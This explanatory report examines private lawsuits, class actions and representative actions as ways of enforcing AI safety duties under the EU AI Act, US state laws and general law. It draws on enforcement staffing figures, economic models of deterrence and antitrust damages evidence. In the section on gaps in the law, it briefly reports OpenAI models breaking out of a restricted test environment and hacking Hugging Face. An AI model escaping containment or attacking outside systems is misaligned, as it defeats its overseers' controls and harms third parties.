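# Private lawsuits and collective actions as a means of enforcing AI safety obligations

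## Who enforces AI safety rules, and what a collective action is

In private enforcement, private persons or organisations sue to penalise or stop a breach of the law. In public enforcement, a regulator, an attorney general or a prosecutor acts against the breach. Both have a long record in competition and privacy law but a short one in artificial intelligence. AI safety obligations are legal duties on a developer or deployer to prevent, test for, disclose or limit harm from an AI system. Some come from new statutes on AI, others from general law such as the rules on defective products, negligence and misleading advertising. Lawmakers have assigned enforcement of most of the new statutes to small public bodies.

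The European Union has a small staff to enforce its AI rules. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, such as the one behind a chatbot. A Commission department called the AI Office exercises that power. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Official counts are slightly higher. A Commission official counted 38 people in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, out of 145 in the whole office, as Soares reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety unit had over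 40, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. By any of these counts, about 70 people in two teams supervise the model providers for a market of some 450 million inhabitants.

Fortune (2026) described a staff expansion of 38 people as already under way, but Soares reported that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 staff by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech site AI Founders. The same article concludes that, with so few officials, the near-term risk for companies is that somebody complains about them, and a random audit is unlikely.

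### What the AI Act requires now

The AI Act, the EU's general statute on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Eight prohibitions, listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, took effect in February 2025. They include bans on social scoring, harmful manipulation, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

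Duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained on. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also address dangers of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of human control. Since 2 August 2026, transparency rules have also required companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes.

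The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They cover AI that sorts job applications, scores exams, decides on credit or keeps critical infrastructure safe. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). So if an algorithm rejects a job applicant this winter, neither the applicant nor a regulator can claim a breach of those rules.

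EU bodies and national authorities share enforcement of the AI Act. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that come from the same provider as the underlying model, and AI systems inside the very large platforms and search engines designated under another EU law, the Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises AI systems used by EU institutions, and national authorities supervise the rest. In its announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission acknowledges that all this depends on member states designating their authorities and giving them adequate resources. A 2025 open letter on the website of epicenter.works, a digital-rights organisation, had warned that missing national laws and under-resourced national authorities would leave gaps in enforcement. If the warning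 is right, enforcement is weakest where national authorities are responsible, which includes the ordinary AI systems that people encounter at work or at the bank.

The AI Office's powers are strong on paper. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For prohibited practices the ceiling is €35 million or 7 percent, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

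The office has started to use these powers, though so far only to request information. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had recently, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. Those questions, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), also cover reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

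Individuals play a small part in enforcement. Anyone can use an online tool to report an AI system that the AI Office supervises, and people who work with AI providers have a separate whistleblowing channel. The office decides what to do with these reports, and the people who make them receive no compensation.

### The United States

Congress has passed no general AI safety law. States have passed their own laws instead, and most of these, including those on frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), leave enforcement to the state's attorney general. An attorney general is usually an elected politician who must divide attention between AI developers and many other targets, such as opioid makers, landlords and robocallers.

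The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the closest thing consumers have to a federal AI regulator. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Consumers cannot sue under that ban themselves, so it goes unenforced wherever the FTC does not act. The agency requested $383.6 million for fiscal year 2026, about a tenth less than the year before, with about 1,100 staff. That budget has to pay for all its consumer protection and antitrust work, of which AI is one part.

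The FTC's political direction has been mixed. President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. That September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children. In December 2025, it cancelled its earlier order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and cited the administration's AI Action Plan as a reason. The agency's willingness to act on AI harms differed between the two cases, although the legal ban had not changed.

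### Money, knowledge and will

Weak public enforcement can have different causes, and lawsuits do not help equally with each of them.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) compares the office's €46.5 million budget with the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute started with. The British institute studies models and has no power to fine anyone, but it competes with the office for the same engineers and can offer them more money. At least two members of the AI Office moved to London that year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, said the office should concentrate its few enforcers on the small number of companies with the most capable models. That is a sensible use of limited staff, but it means other companies can expect little attention.

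A well-funded regulator could still lack knowledge. Regulators of aircraft or medicines work with standards set by someone other than the manufacturer, but such standards are limited for frontier AI. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly define what compliance and safety mean. They decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. An open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, whose backers included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, similarly objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. It called for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, as Uuk recounted.

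According to Virkkunen, most staff in the Commission's safety unit have technical backgrounds. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, is its lead scientific adviser. These people can judge evidence once they have it, but getting it is harder, and the power to compel documents and model access probably matters more for that than the number of staff.

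Enforcement also depends on political will. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under its digital competition rules, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay a very big price, as Soares reported. Researchers and campaigners wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, urging her to make full use of the powers the law already gave her. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, names Yoshua Bengio among them. The *New York Times* reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the AI Act's implementation and that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

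The evidence on political will is mixed. The Google fine is a sign that Brussels will penalise American companies despite threats, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over sexualised images from its Grok tool. Not every delay shows weakness, either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real", but Raposo is a critic who thinks the Act overregulates.

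Lack of will also differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the industry it supervises. A commissioner who holds back for fear of American tariffs has yielded to a foreign government, while one who holds back because providers have persuaded her that their own tests suffice is closer to capture. The two can look alike from outside, and a private claimant who doesn't need the regulator's permission can sue in either case.

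Some enforcement gaps come from the law rather than the enforcer. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Act covered the episode, as Uuk relayed from the same newspaper report. More staff would not have resolved that uncertainty. A private suit under the AI Act would face the same exemption, but a suit for ordinary negligence would not, which is one reason the general law matters so much for private enforcement.

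### One chatbot, many claimants

The terms used in group litigation are easiest to learn through an example. Suppose a company sells a health chatbot to one million people in the United States and one million in the EU. Each pays an extra $20 or €20 for a feature that the company advertises as having passed medical tests, which it never ran. Nearly all users lose only that money, but thirty in the United States and thirty in the EU follow the chatbot's advice on a drug dose and suffer lasting organ damage.

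Users can sue over a breach of the AI statute only if it contains a private right of action, a provision that lets private persons sue over violations. If only the attorney general may enforce the statute, users must rely on general law and argue that the advertisement was false, the product was defective, or the company was careless. The missing tests may still serve as evidence.

Individual suits are pointless for the million Americans who each lost $20, because an hour of a lawyer's time costs more than that. In a class action, one or a few users sue for everyone in the same position, so the claims together are worth $20 million. A judge must first grant certification, which allows the case to proceed on behalf of a class. For claims to money, US federal courts consider, among other things, whether the questions that the members share outweigh those that differ from person to person. They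 do here, because everyone saw the same promise and whether the company ran the tests is the same question for every member.

A court would probably refuse to certify the thirty injured Americans as a class, because each must prove what the chatbot told them, that they took the dose, and that the dose caused the damage. It might instead place their suits in a coordinated proceeding, in which one judge oversees the pre-trial work for all of them, such as the disclosure of the company's internal documents and the questioning of its engineers. Each suit would remain separate and have its own outcome.

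A default rule determines who is in the group. US class actions for damages are opt-out, so the result binds every member who does not leave in time. This makes the group large, but it puts the thirty injured users at risk. If the class covers all claims arising from the feature, a $20 settlement may extinguish the $1 million claim of an injured user who overlooks the notice. Careful lawyers therefore exclude injury claims from the class definition. Under an opt-in rule, the result binds only those who join. If one user in fifty joins, the group shrinks to 20,000 people and the company's exposure falls from $20 million to $400,000.

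Europeans would use a representative action, which is brought by a qualified entity rather than a user. A qualified entity is a consumer organisation or public body that an EU member state has approved to bring such cases. It can seek an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to withdraw the untested feature. All users benefit from an injunction without having to sign up. The entity can also seek redress, meaning refunds or compensation. Each member state chooses whether redress is opt-in or opt-out, but consumers who live in another member state must always opt in. Article 110 of the AI Act allows representative actions over breaches of the Act.

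| Route | Who sues | For what | Whom the result binds, besides the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual suit | One injured user | Compensation for that user's injury | That user |
| Coordinated proceeding (US) | Thirty injured users, each with a separate suit | Compensation for each injury | Each user, in that user's own suit only |
| Class action for damages (US) | One or a few users on behalf of a million | Refunds, or statutory damages where a law provides them | Every member who has not opted out |
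| Representative action for an injunction (EU) | A qualified entity | Withdrawal or repair of the feature | No user, though all benefit |
| Representative action for redress (EU) | A qualified entity | Refunds or compensation | Users who opted in, or who did not opt out, depending on the country |

The amount a company could owe in a lawsuit can also depend on statutory damages, a sum the law sets for each breach, which the company owes without proof of how much anyone lost. At $1,000 per user, the American users' $20 million claim becomes a claim for $1 billion. People in this field have long disagreed over whether such a sum is a proper deterrent or an absurd windfall.

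A follow-on suit rests on a regulator's earlier finding: the AI Office establishes that a company broke the law, and users then claim their losses. In a stand-alone suit, the claimants carry the whole burden of proof, including proof of the breach. Follow-on suits are cheaper and safer for claimants, but they are possible only where the regulator has already found a breach. If an office with some 70 enforcers produces a handful of findings a year, follow-on suits can make those few breaches more expensive for the companies responsible, but only stand-alone suits can address the rest.

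### Deterrence, independence and expertise

Whether private suits can do what understaffed regulators cannot turns on three tests.

Deterrence comes first because compensation alone does not make an AI system safer. Lawsuits deter when the prospect of being sued leads companies to take care beforehand. In the health chatbot example, the question is whether the maker would have run the medical trials if it had known what users could claim. A large payment years after the injury deters only if developers expected it when they decided what to release.

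Independence from capture depends on whether claimants can bring and finish a case that the industry, or a government friendly to it, would prefer to see dropped. Private claimants are not under a minister's control, but they rely on lawyers and funders, who may prefer a quick settlement to an order that changes the product. Legislators can also repeal the right to sue.

Lack of technical expertise is a problem for both claimants and courts. A claimant has to obtain the company's internal records, understand them, and persuade a judge with no technical training that the tests were missing or inadequate. A user suing over a liver injury starts with a chat log, whereas the AI Office can demand the internal records by letter and have its own engineers examine the model.

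## The economic case for private enforcement and the objections to it

Economists usually assume that a company treats a possible penalty as a cost like any other. On that assumption, it complies with a law when the probability of a penalty multiplied by its size exceeds the cost of compliance. If several enforcers can each impose a penalty, the expected penalties add up. Some companies obey the law even when breaking it would be cheaper, but a rule that relies on their goodwill is least effective against the companies that most need regulating.

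A class action can deter a violation that a regulator's fine alone would not, as a hypothetical example shows. A company must spend $30 million testing an AI system before release. If it skips the tests, faults in the system cost 2 million users $40 each, or $80 million in all. A regulator has a 10 percent chance of imposing a $100 million fine, an expected cost of only $10 million, so the company breaks the law. A class action with a 30 percent chance of recovering the users' full loss adds $24 million. Breaking the law now has an expected cost of $34 million, so the company runs the tests.

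| Who enforces | Expected cost of skipping the tests | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator alone | $10m | Skips them |
| Regulator, then a follow-on suit that always succeeds | $10m + $8m = $18m | Skips them |
| Regulator and a stand-alone class action for the loss | $10m + $24m = $34m | Runs them |
| Regulator and a class action for $1,000 per user | $10m + $600m = $610m | Runs them |

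A follow-on suit does not change the decision here, because it can succeed only in the 10 percent of cases that the regulator catches and so adds at most $8 million.

Statutory damages of $1,000 per user would raise the exposure to $2 billion, 25 times the harm. Damages of about $117 per user would be enough to make the company's expected cost equal the $80 million harm. The excess hardly matters if the company knows that it is in breach and can fix the problem for $30 million. But if the law is vague, the company may withdraw a useful product, or spend far more than $80 million to avoid an $80 million harm. The excess also distorts settlements, because a company with a 95 percent chance of winning still has an expected loss of $100 million and might reasonably pay tens of millions to end a case that it ought to win.

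### Why nobody sues over $40

As with the $20 losses from the health chatbot, the deterrent depends on users suing together. Suppose that proving the breach costs $5 million, mostly for lawyers and for engineers who examine the system. A user with a 30 percent chance of recovering $40 can expect $12 from a suit. But the same proof serves every user's claim, so if 2 million users sue together, it costs $2.50 each. A lawyer who works for a quarter of the recovery can expect $6 million from the class action, enough to make the case worth taking.

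Normally the victim decides whether to sue and on what terms to settle. William Landes and Richard Posner observed in *The Private Enforcement of Law* (1974) that in a class action over small losses, the lawyer in effect makes those decisions, under court supervision that they thought was probably weak. They also thought that class members would receive little or nothing. Who receives the money does not matter for deterrence as long as the company pays it, but the lawyer's control over the claim affects how much the company pays.

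### Liability or regulation

More regulators could also raise the expected cost of a breach, so the case for lawsuits depends on what lawsuits do better than regulators. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared safety regulation, which sets rules in advance, with liability, which makes injurers pay for harm afterwards. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), he argued that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

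**Knowledge of the risk.** A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), puts the comparison in mathematical form. The more a company spends on care, *x*, the lower the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident does harm *h*, which differs from company to company. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*, the cost of care plus the expected harm, so more dangerous companies should spend more. A regulator who cannot tell the companies apart has to set one standard for all, and the best one suits a company of average danger. The safest companies then spend too much and the most dangerous too little. Liability avoids this problem because each company chooses its level of care based on what it knows about the harm it could do.

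AI developers generally know their own models better than any official does, which favours liability. But Shavell also considered the case where all companies face a danger that only the regulator understands. If companies underestimate the danger, liability leaves them too careless, and a regulatory standard can correct the mistake. A government agency with secret intelligence on how attackers use AI models might have this kind of knowledge.

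A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns. If it spends *x* on precautions, it has a probability *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. With assets *y* and a probability *q* of being sued for the harm, it minimises *x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)*, where *min(h, y)* is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A company with $1 billion in assets that could cause $10 billion of harm will therefore take no more care than if the harm were $1 billion, so damages are a poor safeguard against catastrophe.

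**Likelihood of a suit.** Under the same formula, the company facing the class action in the example, with harm of $80 million and a 30 percent chance of having to pay, takes care as if the harm were $24 million. Shavell argued that victims may not sue because the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. Class actions help with thinly spread harm, but they do little for a job applicant who never learns that an algorithm made the decision.

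**Administrative cost.** A regulator checks companies whether or not they have hurt anyone, whereas a court examines a company's care only after an accident. Shavell (2012) showed in a later model that this makes negligence law cheaper to enforce, and that courts should therefore examine each case in more detail than a regulator would. The saving is attractive for an office with 36 people to evaluate AI models. But courts lose much of this advantage if a statute also allows suits over breaches that caused no harm.

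In Shavell's model, liability alone is best when every victim sues and every company can pay, and regulation alone is best when suits are very unlikely or companies can pay very little. Between those extremes, using both is best. In the 1983 working version of his article on the four conditions, Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment need direct regulation in important respects. The most capable AI models probably pose such hazards, so lawsuits should supplement regulation rather than replace it.

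The model also implies that a regulator can often set a lower standard when companies can be held liable, because the threat of a suit leads the more dangerous ones to exceed it. This supports one objection to collective actions in Europe. In *The Impact of Increased Mass Litigation in Europe*, a study from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Erixon, Guinea and colleagues (2025) argue that the EU is encouraging private suits while keeping its detailed rules and public enforcement in place, so companies bear the cost of both systems.

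The study's estimates of that cost are much weaker. It projects that private enforcement could cost European businesses between €28.3 billion and €84.8 billion, but this range rests mostly on an assumption that the effects in Europe would be 10, 20 or 30 percent of those measured in the United States. The costs include settlement payments, some of which simply return money to people the companies harmed, and the estimates do not subtract any harm that suits prevent. The European Justice Forum, a coalition that includes businesses, commissioned the study.

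### Too many suits or too few

Even if suits are useful in principle, claimants may not bring the right number of them. Shavell (1997), in *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive*, pointed out that claimants ignore both the legal expense a suit forces on other people and its effect in deterring future harm. Someone who has lost $50,000 will spend $20,000 on a suit that costs the defendant and the court another $40,000, even if no affordable precaution would have prevented the loss. A user who lost $40 will not sue, even if a credible threat of suit would have prevented $80 million of harm at a cost of $30 million. So one cannot tell from the number of suits alone whether there is too much litigation.

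Landes and Posner gave a reason to expect too much enforcement when enforcers work for profit. Detection is expensive and fines are cheap to collect, so the least expensive way to deter is to catch few offenders and fine them heavily. If a breach causes $80 million of harm and has a 10 percent chance of being detected, an $800 million fine makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. A public agency can impose that fine and keep its staff small. Private enforcers who collect the fine for themselves will keep hiring investigators until the expense uses up the profit. If detection rises to 50 percent, the expected penalty becomes $400 million, five times the harm, and society has also paid for investigations that the high fine should have made unnecessary.

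The paper compares private enforcement with ideal public enforcement, and acknowledges that it does not show real agencies to be better. The problem also disappears when detection takes no effort, and the paper suggests this is why the law leaves accidents and broken contracts to private suits. Parents who sue over what a chatbot told their child already know which chatbot it was. A lawyer who searches product documentation for missing safety tests is much closer to the bounty hunter in the model, especially if the statute offers a fixed sum for each user.

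Badly drafted rules make this worse. Legislators can rarely define exactly the conduct they want to forbid, so most rules also forbid some harmless conduct. Police officers overlook trivial traffic offences, but Landes and Posner pointed out that a profit-seeking enforcer has no reason to be lenient if a harmless breach pays as well as a harmful one. New AI statutes contain many untested definitions, and private lawyers would quickly find the mistakes in them.

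### Who can drop a case

Central to the capture argument for private suits is the concern that an agency that can overlook a harmless breach can also overlook a harmful one by a politically connected company. A minister or a newly appointed official can drop an agency's case, but not a private claimant's. The FTC could cancel its own order against Rytr, but it could not have cancelled a judgment won by Rytr's customers.

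However, a lawyer's financial interests can differ from the users', and a company can legally take advantage of this by settling early. In the invented example, taking the class action to judgment costs the lawyer $5 million and brings an expected fee of $6 million, for a net gain of $1 million. Suppose the company offers to settle for $8 million before the lawyer has spent much. The lawyer's fee would be a quarter of that, or $2 million, so the lawyer does better by accepting. The users would receive $6 million, compared with an expected $18 million from a trial. If the company foresees this, the class action adds only $8 million to the cost of a breach, and the company still skips the tests.

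Landes and Posner also noticed that an offender might arrange for a friendly enforcer to catch him. Something similar can happen in an opt-out class action, because a company facing several rival lawyers can settle the whole class's claims with whichever lawyer asks for least. American judges must approve class settlements for this reason. Their review does protect the class, but both sides want the deal by then, and the judge may hear from nobody with a strong reason to oppose it.

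### Giving the agency a role

Some American statutes involve the regulator in private suits to keep their benefits while limiting excessive litigation. California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 lets workers sue employers for penalties over breaches of labour law. A worker must first notify the state labour agency. The agency then has about two months to decide whether to investigate, and the worker may sue if it does not. Most of the penalty goes to the state. Since a reform in 2024, employers who took reasonable steps to comply before the notice owe at most 15 percent of the usual penalty, and those who do so promptly afterwards owe at most 30 percent. An AI statute could easily copy this design, although notice achieves little if the agency lacks the staff to review it.

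Other laws bar private suits while an agency is prosecuting. Under the federal Clean Water Act, residents can sue a polluter after 60 days' notice unless the government is "diligently prosecuting" its own case. This prevents duplicate suits, but it also lets a captured agency protect a company by suing it first. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2000, a polluter that had received such a notice asked South Carolina's environmental agency to sue it. The company's own lawyer drafted the complaint and paid the filing fee. The agency settled for $100,000 on the last day before the residents could sue. The trial judge ruled that this was not diligent prosecution and let the residents' case go ahead.

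The False Claims Act gives the government a larger role. It lets private persons, called relators, sue in the government's name over fraud against the federal budget, such as a hospital billing for treatment it never gave. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* explains that a relator must notify the government, which has 60 days to decide whether to take over the case. If the government declines, the relator can continue alone and keep up to 30 percent of the recovery, a higher maximum than if the government joins. Only the first relator to file may sue over a given fraud, and the Act generally bars suits based on public information.

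In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General*, Engstrom (2012) analysed more than 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Relators who sued repeatedly won less often than those who sued once, but recovered much more when they won. That could mean that experienced relators choose harder and more valuable cases, or that they file many weak suits and earn most of their money from a few large successes. Either way, a low success rate is poor evidence that repeat claimants are a nuisance.

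Knowledge of an industry did not guarantee useful suits. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (2012), a blog post about the article, reports that business competitors of the accused company won often but recovered little. Engstrom suggested that some of them were suing as part of a wider commercial dispute. AI developers would be well placed to notice tests that their rivals had not run, and they would have similar reasons to sue for advantage.

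*Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (Engstrom, 2013) examined how the Justice Department decides which private suits to join. Many commentators at the time wanted to give other agencies the same power, despite very little evidence on how it works. Engstrom mostly rejected accusations that the department acts for partisan reasons or ignores the merits, but found that its decisions also depended on its limited resources and on the defendant's identity and corporate power. According to Stanford Law School, the department was less likely to join cases against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors.

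Capture is one explanation for that pattern. Another is that large companies spend heavily on their defense, and a department with limited staff can achieve more by pursuing other cases. The effect would be much the same for AI, because the companies that train the most capable models are among the richest in the world. It therefore matters whether a private claimant can proceed when the agency declines to act. Under the False Claims Act, a relator usually can, although the government can seek dismissal. If an agency's silence ended the case, private claimants would have no independence from the agency.

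### The argument over AI bills

American legislators who draft AI bills have to decide whether anyone besides the attorney general may enforce them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute in Washington, Goldberg and Hansen urge states to leave private rights of action out of these bills. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm known for defending companies. They accept suits by people whom AI has injured, and note that the attorneys general of Massachusetts and Oregon consider existing law sufficient for those suits. They object to suits in which lawyers collect penalties for a breach that hurt nobody.

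Critics of private enforcement have plenty of examples. A federal law on unwanted calls and texts lets people claim up to $1,500 for each one, and claimants filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67 percent more than the year before. In California, lawyers sued car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate", and nail salons for using the same bottle of polish on several customers. The state's voters stopped much of this in 2004 by limiting such suits to people who had lost money or property.

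These cases support reforming private suits more than banning them. The rise in filings could reflect greedy lawyers or many illegal calls, and the count alone can't show which. In the largest case that Goldberg and Hansen cite, a court ordered the marketing company ViSalus to pay $925 million. The appeals court upheld the finding that ViSalus had broken the law, and objected only that the total might be unconstitutionally large. A cap on total damages would have resolved that objection. A 1995 reform of securities suits required investors to identify the false statement and show an actual loss, and Goldberg and Hansen themselves say it largely worked.

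They also rely on US Supreme Court rulings that people can sue in federal court only over a concrete injury. They overstate *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), writing that the court held that a man's suit over false information in an online profile should be dismissed. The court sent the case back to the appeals court, which let him continue. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) supports them better. The court ruled that people whose credit files contained false terrorist alerts could not claim damages if the company had never sent the files to anyone. State courts do not have to follow the concrete-injury rule, so the wording of state AI laws could decide whether such suits are possible.

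A requirement of injury fits some AI obligations better than others. The 2 million users who each lost $40 would meet it, though they would still need a class action. But a duty to test a model for dangerous abilities is meant to prevent injury, and if only injured people can sue over it, private enforcement starts only after the harm has happened. The law could let people seek an injunction before anyone is injured and reserve damages for those who are. That would remove most of the profit from suing over technical breaches, but lawyers would have little reason to take injunction cases unless the company had to pay their fees. In federal court, claimants would still have to show that the harm was imminent.

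Goldberg and Hansen's most persuasive argument is that a regulator can investigate before deciding whom to penalise. This matters because when an AI system makes a harmful mistake, the cause may lie with the developer, the company that deployed it or the user. Private lawyers, they say, sue before they investigate. A regulator can also explain to a whole industry what the law requires by publishing an order, which a confidential private settlement cannot do. There is surprisingly little evidence on how private suits change the law over time. Engstrom (2014), in *Private Enforcement’s Pathways*, noted that legal scholars had produced no sustained analysis of how these suits shape legal duties as a regulatory system ages.

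Their preferred alternative, a chance to correct a breach before any penalty, has a serious weakness. They report that California's attorney general brought companies into compliance with the state's privacy law in 75 percent of the cases in which his office sent a notice. That is a good result among companies that received a notice, but a company that knows it can wait for one has little reason to comply beforehand. In the invented example, running the tests now costs $30 million, while waiting carries a 10 percent chance of having to run them later, an expected cost of $3 million. The reduced penalties in California's labour law are a better compromise, because a company that delays still pays something.

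Goldberg and Hansen would go further and protect any company that complies with AI regulation from all penalties. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) make a respectable economic argument for this in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*. They reason that courts make mistakes, that the resulting uncertainty discourages useful innovation, and that compliance with a safety standard should therefore sometimes block liability completely and sometimes only reduce it. How much protection compliance should give depends on the quality of the standard. While AI developers still partly decide for themselves what counts as an adequate test, complete protection would let them help set the standard that shields them from liability.

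The political record of private rights of action is no longer as one-sided as Goldberg and Hansen found it. They reported that AI bills with such rights had failed, and that Vermont's governor had vetoed a privacy bill containing even a narrow one, which would have applied only to data brokers and companies with data on at least 100,000 residents and would have expired after two years. But in October 2025 California enacted SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that lets a person who has suffered an actual injury from a violation sue for an injunction and for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

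## Antitrust damages suits in the United States and Britain

Americans have been able to sue over price-fixing and monopolisation since 1890, which gives drafters of AI bills more than a century of experience to draw on when deciding whether to allow private suits. Congress made these suits attractive by letting anyone who suffers a loss to "business or property" recover three times that loss, plus the cost of their lawyers. A claimant who loses does not have to pay the defendant's lawyers. Each member of a cartel is liable for the overcharges of all its members and cannot make the others contribute. Buyers can also sue together as an opt-out class.

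A suit against Dow Chemical shows how these rules can increase a company's liability. Buyers of the chemicals used in polyurethane foam accused Dow and several competitors of fixing prices from 1999 to 2003. Bayer, BASF and Huntsman settled for a total of $139 million, while Dow went to trial. In 2013 a jury in Kansas put the overcharge at $400 million. The judge tripled that to $1.2 billion and then subtracted the $139 million, which left Dow owing about $1.06 billion. Part of that was for overcharges on its competitors' sales. If he had subtracted the settlements before tripling, Dow would have owed about $780 million. Dow settled for $835 million in 2016, while its appeal was before the Supreme Court.

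Companies in Dow's position have a strong reason to settle early, because the last defendant left can end up paying for everyone. But triple damages are less generous than they sound, because courts rarely add interest for the years before judgment, and Dow paid in 2016 for sales that went back to 1999. The rules also cover only losses to business or property, which excludes bodily injury. Legislators who copied them into an AI statute would have to change that wording before a patient injured by a chatbot could benefit.

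### What sixty large cases recovered

*Benefits From Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Lande and Davis, 2008) examined forty of the largest recent successful private suits. Plaintiffs recovered between $18 billion and $19.6 billion in cash, not counting coupons, discounts or court orders to change a business practice. That was more than four times the criminal antitrust fines of about $4.2 billion that the Justice Department obtained from 1990 to 2007. *Towards an Empirical and Theoretical Assessment of Private Antitrust Enforcement* (Davis and Lande, 2013) added twenty cases, which brought the total to between $33.8 billion and $35.8 billion.

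Private lawyers, rather than the government, first uncovered almost half of the violations in the original forty cases. This matters more than the totals for AI, because its regulators are small.

Lande and Davis looked for large successes, so their totals cannot show how often private suits fail or what they cost companies that had done nothing wrong. The comparison with criminal fines is also uneven, because the department seeks such fines mainly from cartels, while the private total includes payments between competitors, such as the $1.25 billion that the chipmaker Intel paid its rival AMD. The figures do show that private suits can take very large sums from companies, which many critics had doubted.

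Most of the cases ended in settlements, in which companies usually admit nothing. Davis and Lande therefore looked for other signs that a claim had merit, such as a guilty plea, a government lawsuit or a ruling against the defendant, and found them in most cases. They also thought it implausible that well-advised companies would pay so much over baseless claims. The settlements are decent evidence of wrongdoing where a cartel had already pleaded guilty, but weaker evidence in stand-alone cases, where the company might have paid because of the threat of triple damages.

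Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubted that the payments achieve much. In *Optimizing Private Antitrust Enforcement* (2010), he argued that damages arrive so late that the managers who broke the law have often moved on. He also pointed out that the money often goes to the wrong people. Federal law generally lets only direct purchasers claim damages, so a distributor can collect for an overcharge it passed on to consumers. Davis and Lande replied that private suits are almost the only way victims of antitrust violations receive any compensation. That answers Crane's objection about who gets the money better than his objection about delay. Dow, for example, settled thirteen years after the alleged foam conspiracy ended.

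Three Justice Department officials, Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett, defended criminal enforcement in *Deterrence and Detection of Cartels* (2012), arguing that the threat of prison deters executives more than any amount their employer has to pay. Lande and Davis had tried to account for this by valuing each year in prison at several million dollars, and still found that private suits deterred more than criminal enforcement. But their result depends on that valuation, and an executive who would risk the company's money may not risk a year in prison for any amount of money.

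Davis and Lande (2018), in *Defying Conventional Wisdom*, complain that critics of private antitrust suits rely on anecdotes and contradict one another. An FTC official called private suits "almost as scandalous as the price-fixing cartels" they target, and critics have accused the suits of deterring both too little and too much. Davis and Lande accept that private enforcement probably deters too little.

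Direct measurements of deterrence are rare because nobody can count the cartels that never formed. In *The Deterrent Effect of Antitrust Enforcement* (1981), Michael Block, Frederick Nold and Joseph Sidak tried to measure it using bread prices in American cities. They found that bakers reduced their mark-ups when the Justice Department brought more price-fixing cases. The fines were small, and they attributed the effect mainly to the prospect of class actions for triple damages. This is good evidence that private suits can change prices, but it comes from one industry decades ago, and government cases triggered the effect.

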